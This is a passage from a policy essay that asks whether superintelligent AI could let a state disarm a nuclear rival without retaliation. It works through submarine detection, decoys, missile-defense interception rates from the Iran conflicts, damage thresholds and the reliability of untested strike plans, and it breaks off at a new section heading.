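North Korea, which has the smallest arsenal in the table above, depends more on hiding its weapons than the other rivals do. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) explains that when the country acquired nuclear weapons, it already had a large force of mobile missiles but an obsolete air force and navy, so it put most of its nuclear strike capability on trucks. An attacker with perfect accuracy but poor surveillance would destroy fewer of North Korea's missiles than it would if the same number were kept in silos.

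### Finding submarines

Navies have spent decades learning to hunt submarines, mostly to protect their ships and coasts from attack submarines. Stefanick (2025) distinguishes this tactical antisubmarine warfare from the strategic kind, which targets missile submarines that stay as far from threats as they can. Tactical work can succeed by sinking or scaring off the submarines that come near, but a disarming strike requires the attacker to locate all the missile submarines at the same moment. If an attacker could keep each of ten submarines in view 90 percent of the time, and lost track of them independently, it would have all ten in view only about 35 percent of the time.

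Most hopes of using AI to find submarines rest on combining the faint sonar, magnetic and radar signals described earlier. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, a 2026 study for the journal International Security, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez found that the only combination offering a real improvement is the use of AI to process sound from underwater microphones. That improvement is incremental, and Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable today.

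Physics explains some of the pessimism about the other methods. The magnetic disturbance from a submarine's steel hull weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from twice as far away requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. A more sensitive sensor also picks up the natural magnetic noise of the sea and the seabed, and the submarine's signal has to be separated from it. Underwater drones could carry sensors closer, but Winter-Levy noted that most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Covering an ocean would take an enormous number of them, some in waters where the rival could find and sabotage them.

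Sanchez's conclusion applies to "currently survivable" fleets, and China's may not be one of them. CSIS says that China's Type 094 missile submarines are two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian boats, and that only one of the six is on patrol at any time. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters near China, from which their missiles can't reach most of the United States. An attacker might not need any breakthrough in AI to destroy these six submarines, but would probably need several to destroy the American fleet.

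Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. That forecast covers technology that specialists can already describe, and Winter-Levy acknowledged that AI might invent entirely new ways of finding submarines. Nobody can usefully estimate the probability of a method that no one has thought of, so the studies by Sanchez and Stefanick are strong evidence about sensors over the next decade but weaker evidence about superintelligence.

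### The limits of combining sensor data

Even an attacker with excellent sensors has to interpret their data. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining data from many sensors may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it.

Matching contacts shows how this can happen. Suppose two sensors each report ten objects, and a program has to match the objects on one list to those on the other. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair them. With a third sensor there are about 13 trillion ways, and each new round of observations multiplies the number again. An efficient method can find the best match between two lists without trying every pairing. With three or more lists, the problem is NP-hard, and exact methods for NP-hard problems become impractically slow as the cases get larger.

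Tracking is still possible, because intractability describes the worst cases and ordinary cases may be easy. Air traffic systems track thousands of aircraft by discarding impossible matches, such as those that would require an airliner to move 50 kilometers in a second. Programs that accept a good answer instead of the best one can also be fast and usually right.

But a disarming strike has to get nearly every case right, and the people hiding the weapons try to create hard ones. An Insight Turkey review of Geist's book describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine false radar and radio signals, AI-generated fakes and floods of misleading information to exploit an adversary's blind spots. The tracking program cannot discard a false contact that looks plausible. The computational argument is therefore much stronger against an attacker facing active deception than against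 one looking for trucks merely parked under trees.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019) judged in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection were frustrating the long-standing American hope of seeing everything on the battlefield. They wrote before the current generation of AI, which can improve both fakes and their detection. In *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist holds that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. The deception argument is thus a reason to doubt that AI will make those forces vulnerable, but it allows for AI to be dangerous in other ways.

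### A rival that responds

In all the models described so far, an attacker faces a force whose size and habits are fixed. A rival that learns of the danger can change both. Suppose an attacker has located all 100 of a rival's launchers and has 200 warheads, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. The rival then adds decoys that the attacker can't tell from real launchers.

| Decoys added | How the attacker uses 200 warheads | Launchers expected to survive |
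|---|---|---|
| None | Two for each launcher | 4 |
| 100 | One for each object | 20 |
| 300 | One for every second object | 60 |

The attacker's missiles and sensors are the same in each row. AI could restore much of the attacker's lost effectiveness. A program that recognized 90 percent of the 300 decoys, but mistook 5 percent of the real launchers for decoys, would reduce the number of survivors from 60 to about 15. That is still nearly four times as many as before the rival took any countermeasures.

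While describing a study by Thomas MacDonald to 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani listed other ways to hide a launcher. Crews can cover stretches of road with netting, so that an attacker watching by satellite loses sight of a truck and can't tell where it will come out. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage, although this would be highly provocative. Faster trucks help too, since doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area an attacker has to cover. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Most of these measures don't require any AI, let alone AI as good as the attacker's.

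Some ways of protecting nuclear weapons also make a crisis more dangerous. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes hiding and hunting as systems that evolve together, and warns that building more nuclear weapons is one way to offset better tracking. China's recent growth shows how quickly the number of targets can increase. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) estimated 250 launchers for the DF-26 missile and about 30 warheads for the new silos. A year later, the estimates were about 300 launchers and about 150 warheads. Some of that increase may reflect better information, and China had many reasons to build. Even so, an attack plan based on the 2025 figures would already be out of date.

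CSIS's estimate for 2035 partly allows for such growth by assuming a larger Chinese force. But it doesn't assume many more decoys, new dispersal habits or a mature system for launching under attack, and CSIS says that changes in how China disperses its missiles would alter the result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon for the stronger view that countermeasures could thwart a disarming strike in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

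### The race between detection and response

Fearon's view depends on rivals having time to adopt countermeasures, and AI could shorten that time. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper OpenAI published in February, gives an example in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The decade to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines and keep them in service until late in the century. Before the last of them first goes on patrol, the science of finding submarines would already be 50 years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired.

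Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast. They say that AI has begun to show promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but that no one has confirmed a breakthrough. Even if AI speeds up the research, a navy still has to manufacture the sensors, place them in the ocean, connect them and test them. Faster research also won't change the sea's background noise by 2040.

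The same AI could speed up the defender's research on quieter propellers and better decoys. But even if research sped up tenfold on both sides, the gains wouldn't cancel out for submarines already in the water, because a navy can't redesign a finished hull. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that construction of the first Columbia-class boat began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They describe defense planning as an attempt to keep two clocks in sync, one for building weapons and one for scientific progress, and they expect AI to speed up only the second.

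The two sides' relative speed matters more than their absolute speed. Suppose an attacker's new detection network starts working in 2036. If the rival discovered the project in 2034 and can deploy good decoys within a year, the attacker never gets an opportunity. If the rival instead needs a new class of submarine that takes 11 years, the attacker has an opportunity from 2036 until 2045. Pimpale's expectation that the attacker's AI would stay ahead of each countermeasure is more plausible if the rival has to build submarines than if it can use netting and painted trucks.

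Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing forces would be enough against a much faster attacker. They propose preparing many different ways of delivering a nuclear weapon, including designs the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They accept that this could start a destabilizing arms race.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was somewhat slow to adapt its submarine technology and the way it used its boats in response to American tracking, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, citing the scholars Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. This advantage may have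 lasted for years, but it applied only to submarines. To disarm the Soviet Union, the United States would also have had to destroy its land-based missiles and bombers at about the same time.

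## Being immune to retaliation

An attacker that destroys 99 percent of a rival's nuclear weapons has nearly disarmed it, but could still lose several cities to retaliation. The attacker's safety depends on how many weapons survive, whether the rival fires them, how many get past any defense, and how much damage the attacker's leaders would accept.

### From the share destroyed to the number that arrive

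Suppose a rival has 300 weapons, each carrying one warhead, and an attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying any one of them. On average, 3 weapons survive. If the chances are independent, the probability that none survive is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one survives.

To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need to succeed against each weapon about 99.965 percent of the time. That means failing only once in roughly 2,850 attempts, instead of once in 100. Smaller arsenals are easier to destroy completely. A 99 percent success rate against each weapon would give a 55 percent chance of destroying all of North Korea's estimated 60 warheads.

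Missile defense makes the strike's task easier, because a retaliating weapon then has to survive the strike and get past the interceptors. If the strike destroys 95 percent of the 300 weapons and the defense stops 90 percent of the rest, each weapon has a 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, chance of reaching its target. An average of 1.5 arrive, and the chance that none do is about 22 percent, which is higher than with the 99 percent strike and no defense. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that either a strike or a defense would be enough by itself, but considers the combination plausible because the defense only has to "mop up" survivors. Even so, the attacker in this example has a 78 percent chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion.

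Submarines change these calculations because all the warheads on a boat survive or sink together. One Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, according to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026). If the rival kept its 300 warheads on three such boats, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of sinking each, an average of 3 warheads would still survive, but the chance that none survived would rise from 5 to 97 percent. In the other 3 percent of cases, 100 or more warheads would survive, and a defense that stopped 90 percent of them would let at least 10 through.

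A shared flaw, such as a leak of the attack date, can save every launcher at once, and it can also weaken the strike and the defense together. If the same satellite network locates the launchers and guides the interceptors, a rival that blinds it weakens both. The strike might then destroy 80 percent of the weapons instead of 95, and the defense might stop 50 percent of the rest instead of 90, so 30 weapons would arrive instead of 1.5. Multiplying the share that survives the strike (0.05) by the share that gets past the defense (0.10) leaves out this possibility. Using one AI system for both targeting and interception would make it more likely.

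### Iran's missiles and the 99 percent figure

Missile defense is prominent in Aschenbrenner's prediction. Situational Awareness cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel as a case in which American, Israeli and allied defenses intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring similar improvements in missile defense, and concluded that the leading state could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

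An Israeli military spokesperson gave the 99 percent figure immediately after the attack, and it counted drones as well as missiles. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, reconstructed the attack from press reports and videos. Iran sent more than 200 slow drones, and aircraft shot down essentially all of them. It also fired 110 to 130 ballistic missiles, but US officials said that about half of these failed or crashed before reaching their targets. Of the 50 to 70 that still threatened Israel, nine or ten hit. If the defenders fired at all 50 to 70, they stopped 80 to 87 percent. Eisenstadt and Nadimi (2024), in *Can Iran Restore Its Missile Mojo?*, estimated that seven to nine got through. The relevant rate is the one for missiles alone, because a major nuclear power would send most of its warheads on ballistic missiles.

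In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, with a larger share of newer models, and sent no drones. Only about 10 percent of the missiles failed on their own, according to *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*, a post on the weapons policy blog Arms Control Wonk. A companion post, *A Firstful of Interceptors*, puts the interception rate at about 80 percent around Tel Aviv but 65 percent at Nevatim air base, the target of about half the missiles. The number of missiles may have overwhelmed the base's defenses, or Israel may have saved its interceptors for populated areas.

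The post also estimates that Israel and the US Navy fired 30 interceptors designed to hit missiles in space, and that these stopped at most 15 missiles, less than a tenth of the attack. The main American defense against intercontinental missiles is also designed to hit warheads in space.

| Period | Ballistic missiles fired at Israel | Share that defenses stopped |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 110 to 130, about half of which failed by themselves | 80 to 87% |
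| October 2024 | About 200 | 80 to 86% near Tel Aviv, about 65% at Nevatim |
| June 2025 | About 550 | 86% |
| February to April 2026 | About 650 | Almost 90% |

The figure for June 2025 comes from the Israeli Defense Ministry. Binnie's *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted* reported that it was the first precise rate Israel had published. In *Defending Israel Against the Iranian Missile Threat*, JINSA, a Washington institute that studies Israeli and American security, called the result an extraordinary achievement. But the defense got worse as the war went on. According to JINSA's *Through Trial and Error, Iran Found Gaps in Israel's Storied Air Defenses*, 8 percent of missiles got through in the first half of the 12-day war and 16 percent in the second half. On June 22, 10 of 27 missiles hit Israel.

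The same thing happened in 2026. About half of Iran's missiles carried cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, according to The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026). Iran released the bombs so high that defenses closer to the ground faced dozens of targets. The Jerusalem Post, citing JINSA, reported that the share of missiles hitting populated areas rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks to about 27 percent from March 13 to 22. Israel was reportedly letting some missiles through to save interceptors. The United States used more than half its THAAD interceptors and 30 to 60 percent of its ship-based SM-3 interceptors, according to Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (2026). The shortage continued into July, when Turse (2026), in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S.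 Air Defenses*, described Iranian attacks that mixed drones with advanced ballistic missiles.

The United Arab Emirates reported the highest interception rate in this war. It said it had stopped 99 percent of nearly 400 missiles by March 10, according to *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war* (Armstrong, 2026). Other Gulf states also reported very high rates, and CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives a range of 80 to 90 percent. If the Emirates' figure is right, all but about four of the missiles were stopped, so a defense can reach 99 percent against conventional missiles from a nearby country.

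### A strike and a defense working together

The 2026 war is also the best recent test of combining strikes with missile defense, as an attacker would need to do. American and Israeli forces bombed Iran's missiles and launchers, while missile defenses tried to intercept what Iran still fired. Lappin reports in *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* that by late March the Israeli military said it had neutralized well over 70 percent of the missiles and launchers and was intercepting 92 percent of the missiles fired.

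Early claims about the bombing were too optimistic. Two weeks into the war, the White House said that Iran's entire ballistic missile capacity was "functionally destroyed", according to JINSA's *Why Israelis Are Still Running for Shelter*. By May, Breaking Defense reported that the United States could confirm the destruction of only about a third of the missiles. Another third might have been damaged, destroyed or buried underground. In November the Israeli news site ynet reported a US estimate that Iran held 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its prewar stock (Ben Ari 2026, in Hebrew). Iran may have built or dug out some of these since the spring.

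Israel believed Iran began the war with 2,500 missiles that could reach it. At least 16 with single warheads and roughly 50 with cluster warheads got through, under 3 percent of the original stock. The missiles killed 24 people. By the standards of conventional war, the defense was very good. But Iran still had about 1,000 missiles it had not fired, and the two allies had needed weeks of bombing to achieve this result. A nuclear power under such an attack would have had weeks to retaliate.

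### The same leakage with nuclear warheads

A conventional warhead like those Iran used can destroy or damage a reinforced concrete building 10 to 20 meters away. Fetter and Wright estimate that a single weapon the size of the Hiroshima bomb, exploding above Tel Aviv, would kill 100,000 people and injure 200,000. Nine or ten such weapons, the number of missiles that got through in April 2024, could kill or injure half the Israeli population and make the country uninhabitable for years. In the 2025 war, about 36 missiles exploded in populated areas, according to *The Twelve-Day War* (Payne, 2025), which draws lessons from that war for Golden Dome.

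Fetter and Wright also calculate how good a nuclear defense would have to be. If ten missiles faced a defense with an 85 percent chance of stopping each, there would be an 80 percent chance that at least one got through. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take an interception rate of 99 percent against ten missiles and 99.8 percent against fifty. The same arithmetic makes a complete first strike so difficult, but the defense faces only the missiles that survive the strike. A strike that destroyed 290 of 300 missiles would leave ten, lowering the required interception rate to 99 percent.

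Protecting the United States would also be harder than protecting Israel. The country is 470 times larger, and intercontinental missiles travel more than twice as fast as the ones Iran fired. Russia and China can add light decoys, which travel alongside the warheads in space because there is no air to slow them. American interceptors built to stop intercontinental missiles have hit their targets in only about half of their scripted tests. Lamb and Grego write that nobody has shown they can intercept even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack, although the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seven decades. They don't expect a robust defense against more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures within 15 years. That applies even to a "ragged retaliation", the weak and disorganized reply that might follow a first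 strike.

Aschenbrenner's answer is mass production. If robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile, the cost and shortages of 2026 would matter little. Fetter and Wright infer that each interceptor in 2024 had a 55 to 60 percent chance of success, assuming the defenders fired two at each missile. At 55 percent, eight independent attempts per missile would stop more than 99.8 percent of missiles. But the attempts are independent only if the defense can recognize the warhead. If the sensors mistake 5 percent of warheads for decoys, the defense can't stop more than 95 percent of warheads unless it has enough interceptors to hit the decoys too.

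Interceptors could avoid the problem of decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any. They would have to be in orbit, and because they move around the Earth, the attacker would need about 1,600 to have one within reach of a single launch. Stopping 16 missiles fired by a submarine from one place would require around 25,000. The United States can't build that many today, though an economy transformed by AI perhaps could. The argument for AI-built defense is therefore much stronger if AI brings an enormous industrial expansion than if it only improves software.

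### How much damage is unacceptable

Officials have given very different answers about how much damage is unacceptable. In the 1960s Robert McNamara's standard for deciding how many weapons the United States should buy was "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy a large fraction of the Soviet Union. In 1965 he put that fraction at a quarter to a third of the population and about two thirds of industry. By 1968 it was a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

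Pentagon calculations from the period suggested that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population, and that 800 would raise this only to about 39 percent. The standard therefore also served as an argument against buying more warheads.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, put the threshold far lower in a 1969 essay in Foreign Affairs. He wrote that real political leaders would recognize in advance that bringing even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities would be a catastrophic blunder. He added, "Ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history".

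The table applies different thresholds to the earlier example of 300 independent weapons. Each threshold, shown at the top of its column, is the number of explosions the attacker's leaders could accept. The table assumes that the rival fires every surviving weapon.

| Strike and defense | Average arrivals | Chance of none | Chance of one at most | Chance of nine at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% destroyed, no defense | 15 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 6% |
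| 99% destroyed, no defense | 3 | 5% | 20% | 99.9% |
| 95% destroyed, 90% of the rest intercepted | 1.5 | 22% | 56% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% destroyed, 90% of the rest intercepted | 0.3 | 74% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

By McNamara's standard, the attacker would be immune in every row, since 15 warheads could not kill a fifth of the population of a country as large as the United States. By Bundy's standard, it would have at best a 74 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. So two analysts could agree on every technical estimate and still disagree about whether AI had made a state invulnerable. Aschenbrenner does not say how many casualties would count as "significant", so the claim of immunity in *Situational Awareness* could be true on one reading and false on another.

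But McNamara and Bundy were answering different questions. McNamara wanted a threat so large that no Soviet leader could doubt it. Bundy was describing what leaders would actually fear, which is closer to what a president considering a disarming strike would have to decide. In his 1963 calculations, Kahn treated fewer than 20 million American deaths as much better than 100 million. That is true, but a president could prefer the smaller number and still refuse to accept it.

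North Korea offers some evidence for a low threshold. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a minuscule economy. Yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons program despite its advantage in warheads. But Fearon also notes that conventional North Korean missiles threaten Seoul. North Korea had that protection before it had nuclear weapons, so its survival doesn't show how much a few warheads add.

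### Cutting the survivors off from their leaders

An attacker might prevent retaliation by cutting the crews of surviving weapons off from their leaders, but probably only temporarily. Fearon argues that the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

The length of a temporary interruption makes a large difference. In a hypothetical case where 20 mobile launchers survive and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding and destroying each one in any given hour, about 11 would remain on average after 6 hours and between one and two after 24 hours. The chance that all 20 are gone after 24 hours would still be only about 19 percent. An interruption of a few minutes therefore helps only if the attacker is already very close to finding everything.

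The defender can make interruption harder. Fearon suggests isolating command systems much more thoroughly from outside networks and combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves are not networked, so a hacker cannot reach them directly.

A government can also prepare for its leaders being killed by letting other people order a retaliatory launch. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the government has been wiped out. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that Washington could pass that authority further down the chain of command if it feared assassination by AI-guided drones.

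The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain that it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the leadership, it automatically gave launch authority to a lower-level officer operating it, so a person still made the final decision. Some American writers have called for a similar system in the United States.

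Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme version, which would fire the arsenal automatically unless it received a coded signal at regular intervals telling it not to. Cutting communications would then trigger retaliation instead of preventing it. An attacker would first have to find and sabotage the system, or forge the signal, and AI-assisted hacking might help with either. The defender would also run a higher risk of accidental war, because a broken radio could stop the signal even if no one had attacked. Goldstein and Salib call such measures "extraordinarily dangerous", but think a government might adopt them if it feared domination enough.

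### Leaders who choose not to reply

Even leaders who can still order retaliation might decide against it. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary who had negotiated arms control with Moscow, described such a case in two articles in 1976. In his scenario, the Soviet Union uses part of its force to attack American missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports. It spares American cities but keeps enough warheads in reserve to destroy them.

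The president still has submarines at sea, whose missiles in the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. The missiles could destroy Soviet cities, but the Soviet reserve would then destroy American cities. The president might therefore give in with thousands of warheads unused. Nitze titled one of the articles "Deterring Our Deterrent".

Restraint of this kind could help an attacker more than better missiles would. An attacker escapes retaliation if none of the rival's weapons survive, or if some survive but the rival doesn't fire them. If a strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, the chance that none survive is about 5 percent. If the rival's leaders were as likely to hold back as to fire the surviving weapons, the attacker's chance of escaping would rise to about 52 percent.

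But the attacker can't control that restraint. Critics of Nitze's scenario argued that no president could be expected to treat such an attack as limited. In 1979 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an attack on American silos alone would kill between 2 and 20 million people, mostly through fallout. A Soviet leader would have had to risk the country's survival on the president holding back after that many deaths. The victim's leader can also give up the choice to hold back by delegating or automating the launch in advance.

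A state that used AI to disarm its rival would be in a stronger position than Nitze's Soviet Union in one respect, because the rival would have only a few weapons left and would face hundreds. But it makes sense for the rival not to retaliate only if it still has something to save. If the attacker aims to dominate the rival permanently or overthrow its government, the surviving leaders have less reason to spare the attacker's cities. An attacker relying on this restraint would have to offer believable limits on what it meant to take.

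*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also considers whether AI could persuade leaders not to retaliate. Its author expects superhuman persuasion to work well on people without AI help, but thinks leaders with their own trustworthy AI advisers would be much harder to manipulate. A rival with no advanced AI would be most exposed. This is speculative, and an attacker would need the persuasion to work within minutes on people who had just learned that a nuclear attack was under way.

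### Revenge without missiles

Interception rates for missiles don't apply to a bomb that arrives some other way. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo that can reach distant coastal targets. According to Fearon, worries about American missile defense appear to have contributed to its development. A submarine could carry it, or Russia might hide it on the seabed in advance. Fearon also mentions underwater drones released near ports from commercial ships, and small nuclear devices smuggled into the attacker's country before any war begins. He points out that smugglers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, and asks why bombs would be different. In 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia.

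AI could also improve the search for such devices by spotting unusual shipments or listening for vehicles near harbors. Fearon grants this but doubts that anything short of "near-universal mind control" could guarantee success against a determined adversary.

A country that hides a bomb in another country also might lose control of the weapon, and discovery could start the war it was trying to deter. Governments would probably consider this only if they expected their missiles to become useless. Better missile defense makes alternatives to missiles more attractive, so a state could make its missile shield nearly perfect without becoming much safer from a nuclear explosion.

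Even one hidden device matters to a state with Bundy's threshold. In the table's best case, the attacker has a 74 percent chance that no missile warhead arrives. A separate 5 percent chance that the rival has hidden a working bomb in one of the attacker's cities would lower the overall chance of escaping retaliation to about 70 percent. The same device would hardly change the decision of leaders who could accept nine explosions.

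### Harm from the attack itself

An attacker can suffer serious harm even if the rival never retaliates. To destroy a silo, a nuclear warhead usually has to explode at or near the ground, where it sucks up soil and makes it radioactive. Most of the fallout from the 950 or so warheads needed to attack China's intercontinental launchers would land in China, but wind would carry some of it to South Korea and Japan, both American allies, and smaller amounts around the world.

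Nuclear winter would be worse. In the early 1980s Carl Sagan and other scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the war, including in the attacking country. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise that high. The danger also depends on the targets, since there is far less to burn around silos in a desert than around command posts in a capital or submarine bases beside a port. A counterforce strike would probably cool the climate less than an attack on the same number of cities, but no attacker could be sure of avoiding a nuclear winter.

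Some of this harm would disappear if the attack did not use nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into a rival's territory, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them. Such an attack would produce no nuclear fallout and start few fires. It would need technology that nobody has, but it is one way very advanced AI could overcome the objection completely instead of only reducing the numbers.

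A weaker state could also turn these effects into a threat. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it could hide a nuclear stockpile in a remote place on its own territory and threaten to set it all off. Missile defenses could not stop these bombs, because they would never leave the country. Goldstein and Salib present nuclear winter as the danger, but a remote place has few buildings and little fuel to burn, so the explosions might produce too little smoke to cause one. A more plausible threat would use the "salted" bombs mentioned in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which contain material chosen to spread long-lasting radioactivity. They would contaminate the state's own territory first and most heavily, so the threat would be believable mainly from a government that already expected to lose everything.

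## Being sure of the ability and being believed to have it

The calculations so far assume that the attacker knows its odds of success. Leaders considering a real strike could only estimate those odds, for a plan that no one had ever carried out. Their rival would make its own estimate with less information, and the two estimates could differ widely.

An ability can be too doubtful to use and still worry a rival enough to change its behavior. If both governments thought an attack had a 10 percent chance of success, the attacker would have little reason to try it, but its rival would have a strong reason to improve its forces.

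### A plan that no one can test

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nobody could reliably estimate the probability that a disarming strike would succeed. The attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles, software and people, and no one could test the whole sequence beforehand. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but it runs every day and its engineers learn from its failures. A disarming strike would happen once, against one rival, in conditions that might never occur again.

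Tiny error rates matter a great deal when there are so many steps. A plan with 2,000 steps that must all work has an 82 percent chance of success if each step works 99.99 percent of the time, but only a 14 percent chance if each works 99.9 percent of the time. Real plans include backups, and Fearon accepts that an attacker could tolerate some minor equipment failures. But planners who rely on a backup need to know whether it would fail for the same reason as the original, and that is just as hard to test.

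Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state cannot test its malware on a rival's actual nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. It would have to practice on a model, which would be only as accurate as the state's knowledge of a highly secret system. It would also need to keep its access to the real network until the attack, and the rival might discover the intrusion at any time.

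Hacking also makes an attacker less sure of its own forces. Fearon points out that a military may not know whether a rival has penetrated its systems, or whether a malfunction is sabotage or an ordinary fault. If both sides are about equally good at hacking, this uncertainty could mildly favor peace, since each would have more reason to doubt that a complex operation would go as planned.

### How many trials would be enough

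Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much a perfect test record proves. If a system fails with probability q, the chance that it works in n independent trials in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives:

q ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, planners can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100 such trials, the rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

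In the earlier example of 300 weapons, an attacker needed a failure rate of 0.035 percent or less to have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. Demonstrating that rate would take about 8,500 trials without a failure. If one trial failed, the attacker would need about 13,500 in total. The table shows what fewer trials would prove.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of destroying all 300 weapons at that rate |
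|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 8,500 | 0.035% | 90% |

The last column gives the lowest odds of success that are still plausible given the test record. The true odds could be much better, and engineers may have other reasons to trust a system. But even 100 perfect tests would not, on their own, let an attacker rule out the possibility that its plan was almost certain to fail.

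An attacker could reach 8,500 trials for some parts of the plan, such as finding launchers, which it can practice without firing anything. If it recorded a predicted location for each of 100 launchers every day, it would have 8,500 predictions in about 12 weeks.

Most of those predictions would not be independent, realistic trials. Seven daily predictions about a launcher that sits in the same garrison all week amount to about one trial. To score a prediction, the attacker also needs another way to learn where the launcher really was. A launcher that the attacker's sensors had never noticed would not appear in the records, so the most dangerous failures would be missing from the attacker's statistics. The rival also largely controls how realistic the trials are, however many the attacker chooses to run. Success in peacetime would show little about whether the attacker could find the same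 crews when they were on alert and using decoys they had kept in storage.

### When the estimate itself is wrong

Nikita Lalwani gave 80,000 Hours the hypothetical example of an adviser telling the president that an AI system can locate all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. Lalwani asked whether the president would believe this or doubt that the system was foolproof, and whether a president who believed it would be certain enough to attack. Lalwani also questioned whether a state could be certain of every location, since it would have to be equally certain that it had seen through every Chinese countermeasure.

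The president's doubt can be put into numbers. Suppose a planning model gives the strike a 99 percent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, perhaps because it mistakes decoys for launchers. If it is wrong, the true chance of success is 20 percent. The overall chance is then:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.911

The risk of failure has risen from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Better missiles would hardly help, because even if they raised the model's estimate of success to 100 percent, the overall chance of success would be only 92 percent. With the same missiles, reducing the chance that the model is wrong from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the overall chance of success to 98 percent. Whether any of these figures is high enough depends on what the leader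 stands to gain and lose.

The 10 percent doubt is an invented figure, but the White House's premature claim about Iran's missiles in 2026 suggests that a president should not assume much less doubt than that. The White House made that mistake after the bombing had begun, when American forces could look at the results. Someone planning a disarming strike would have to judge the results in advance.

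### Whether AI could make an untested plan trustworthy

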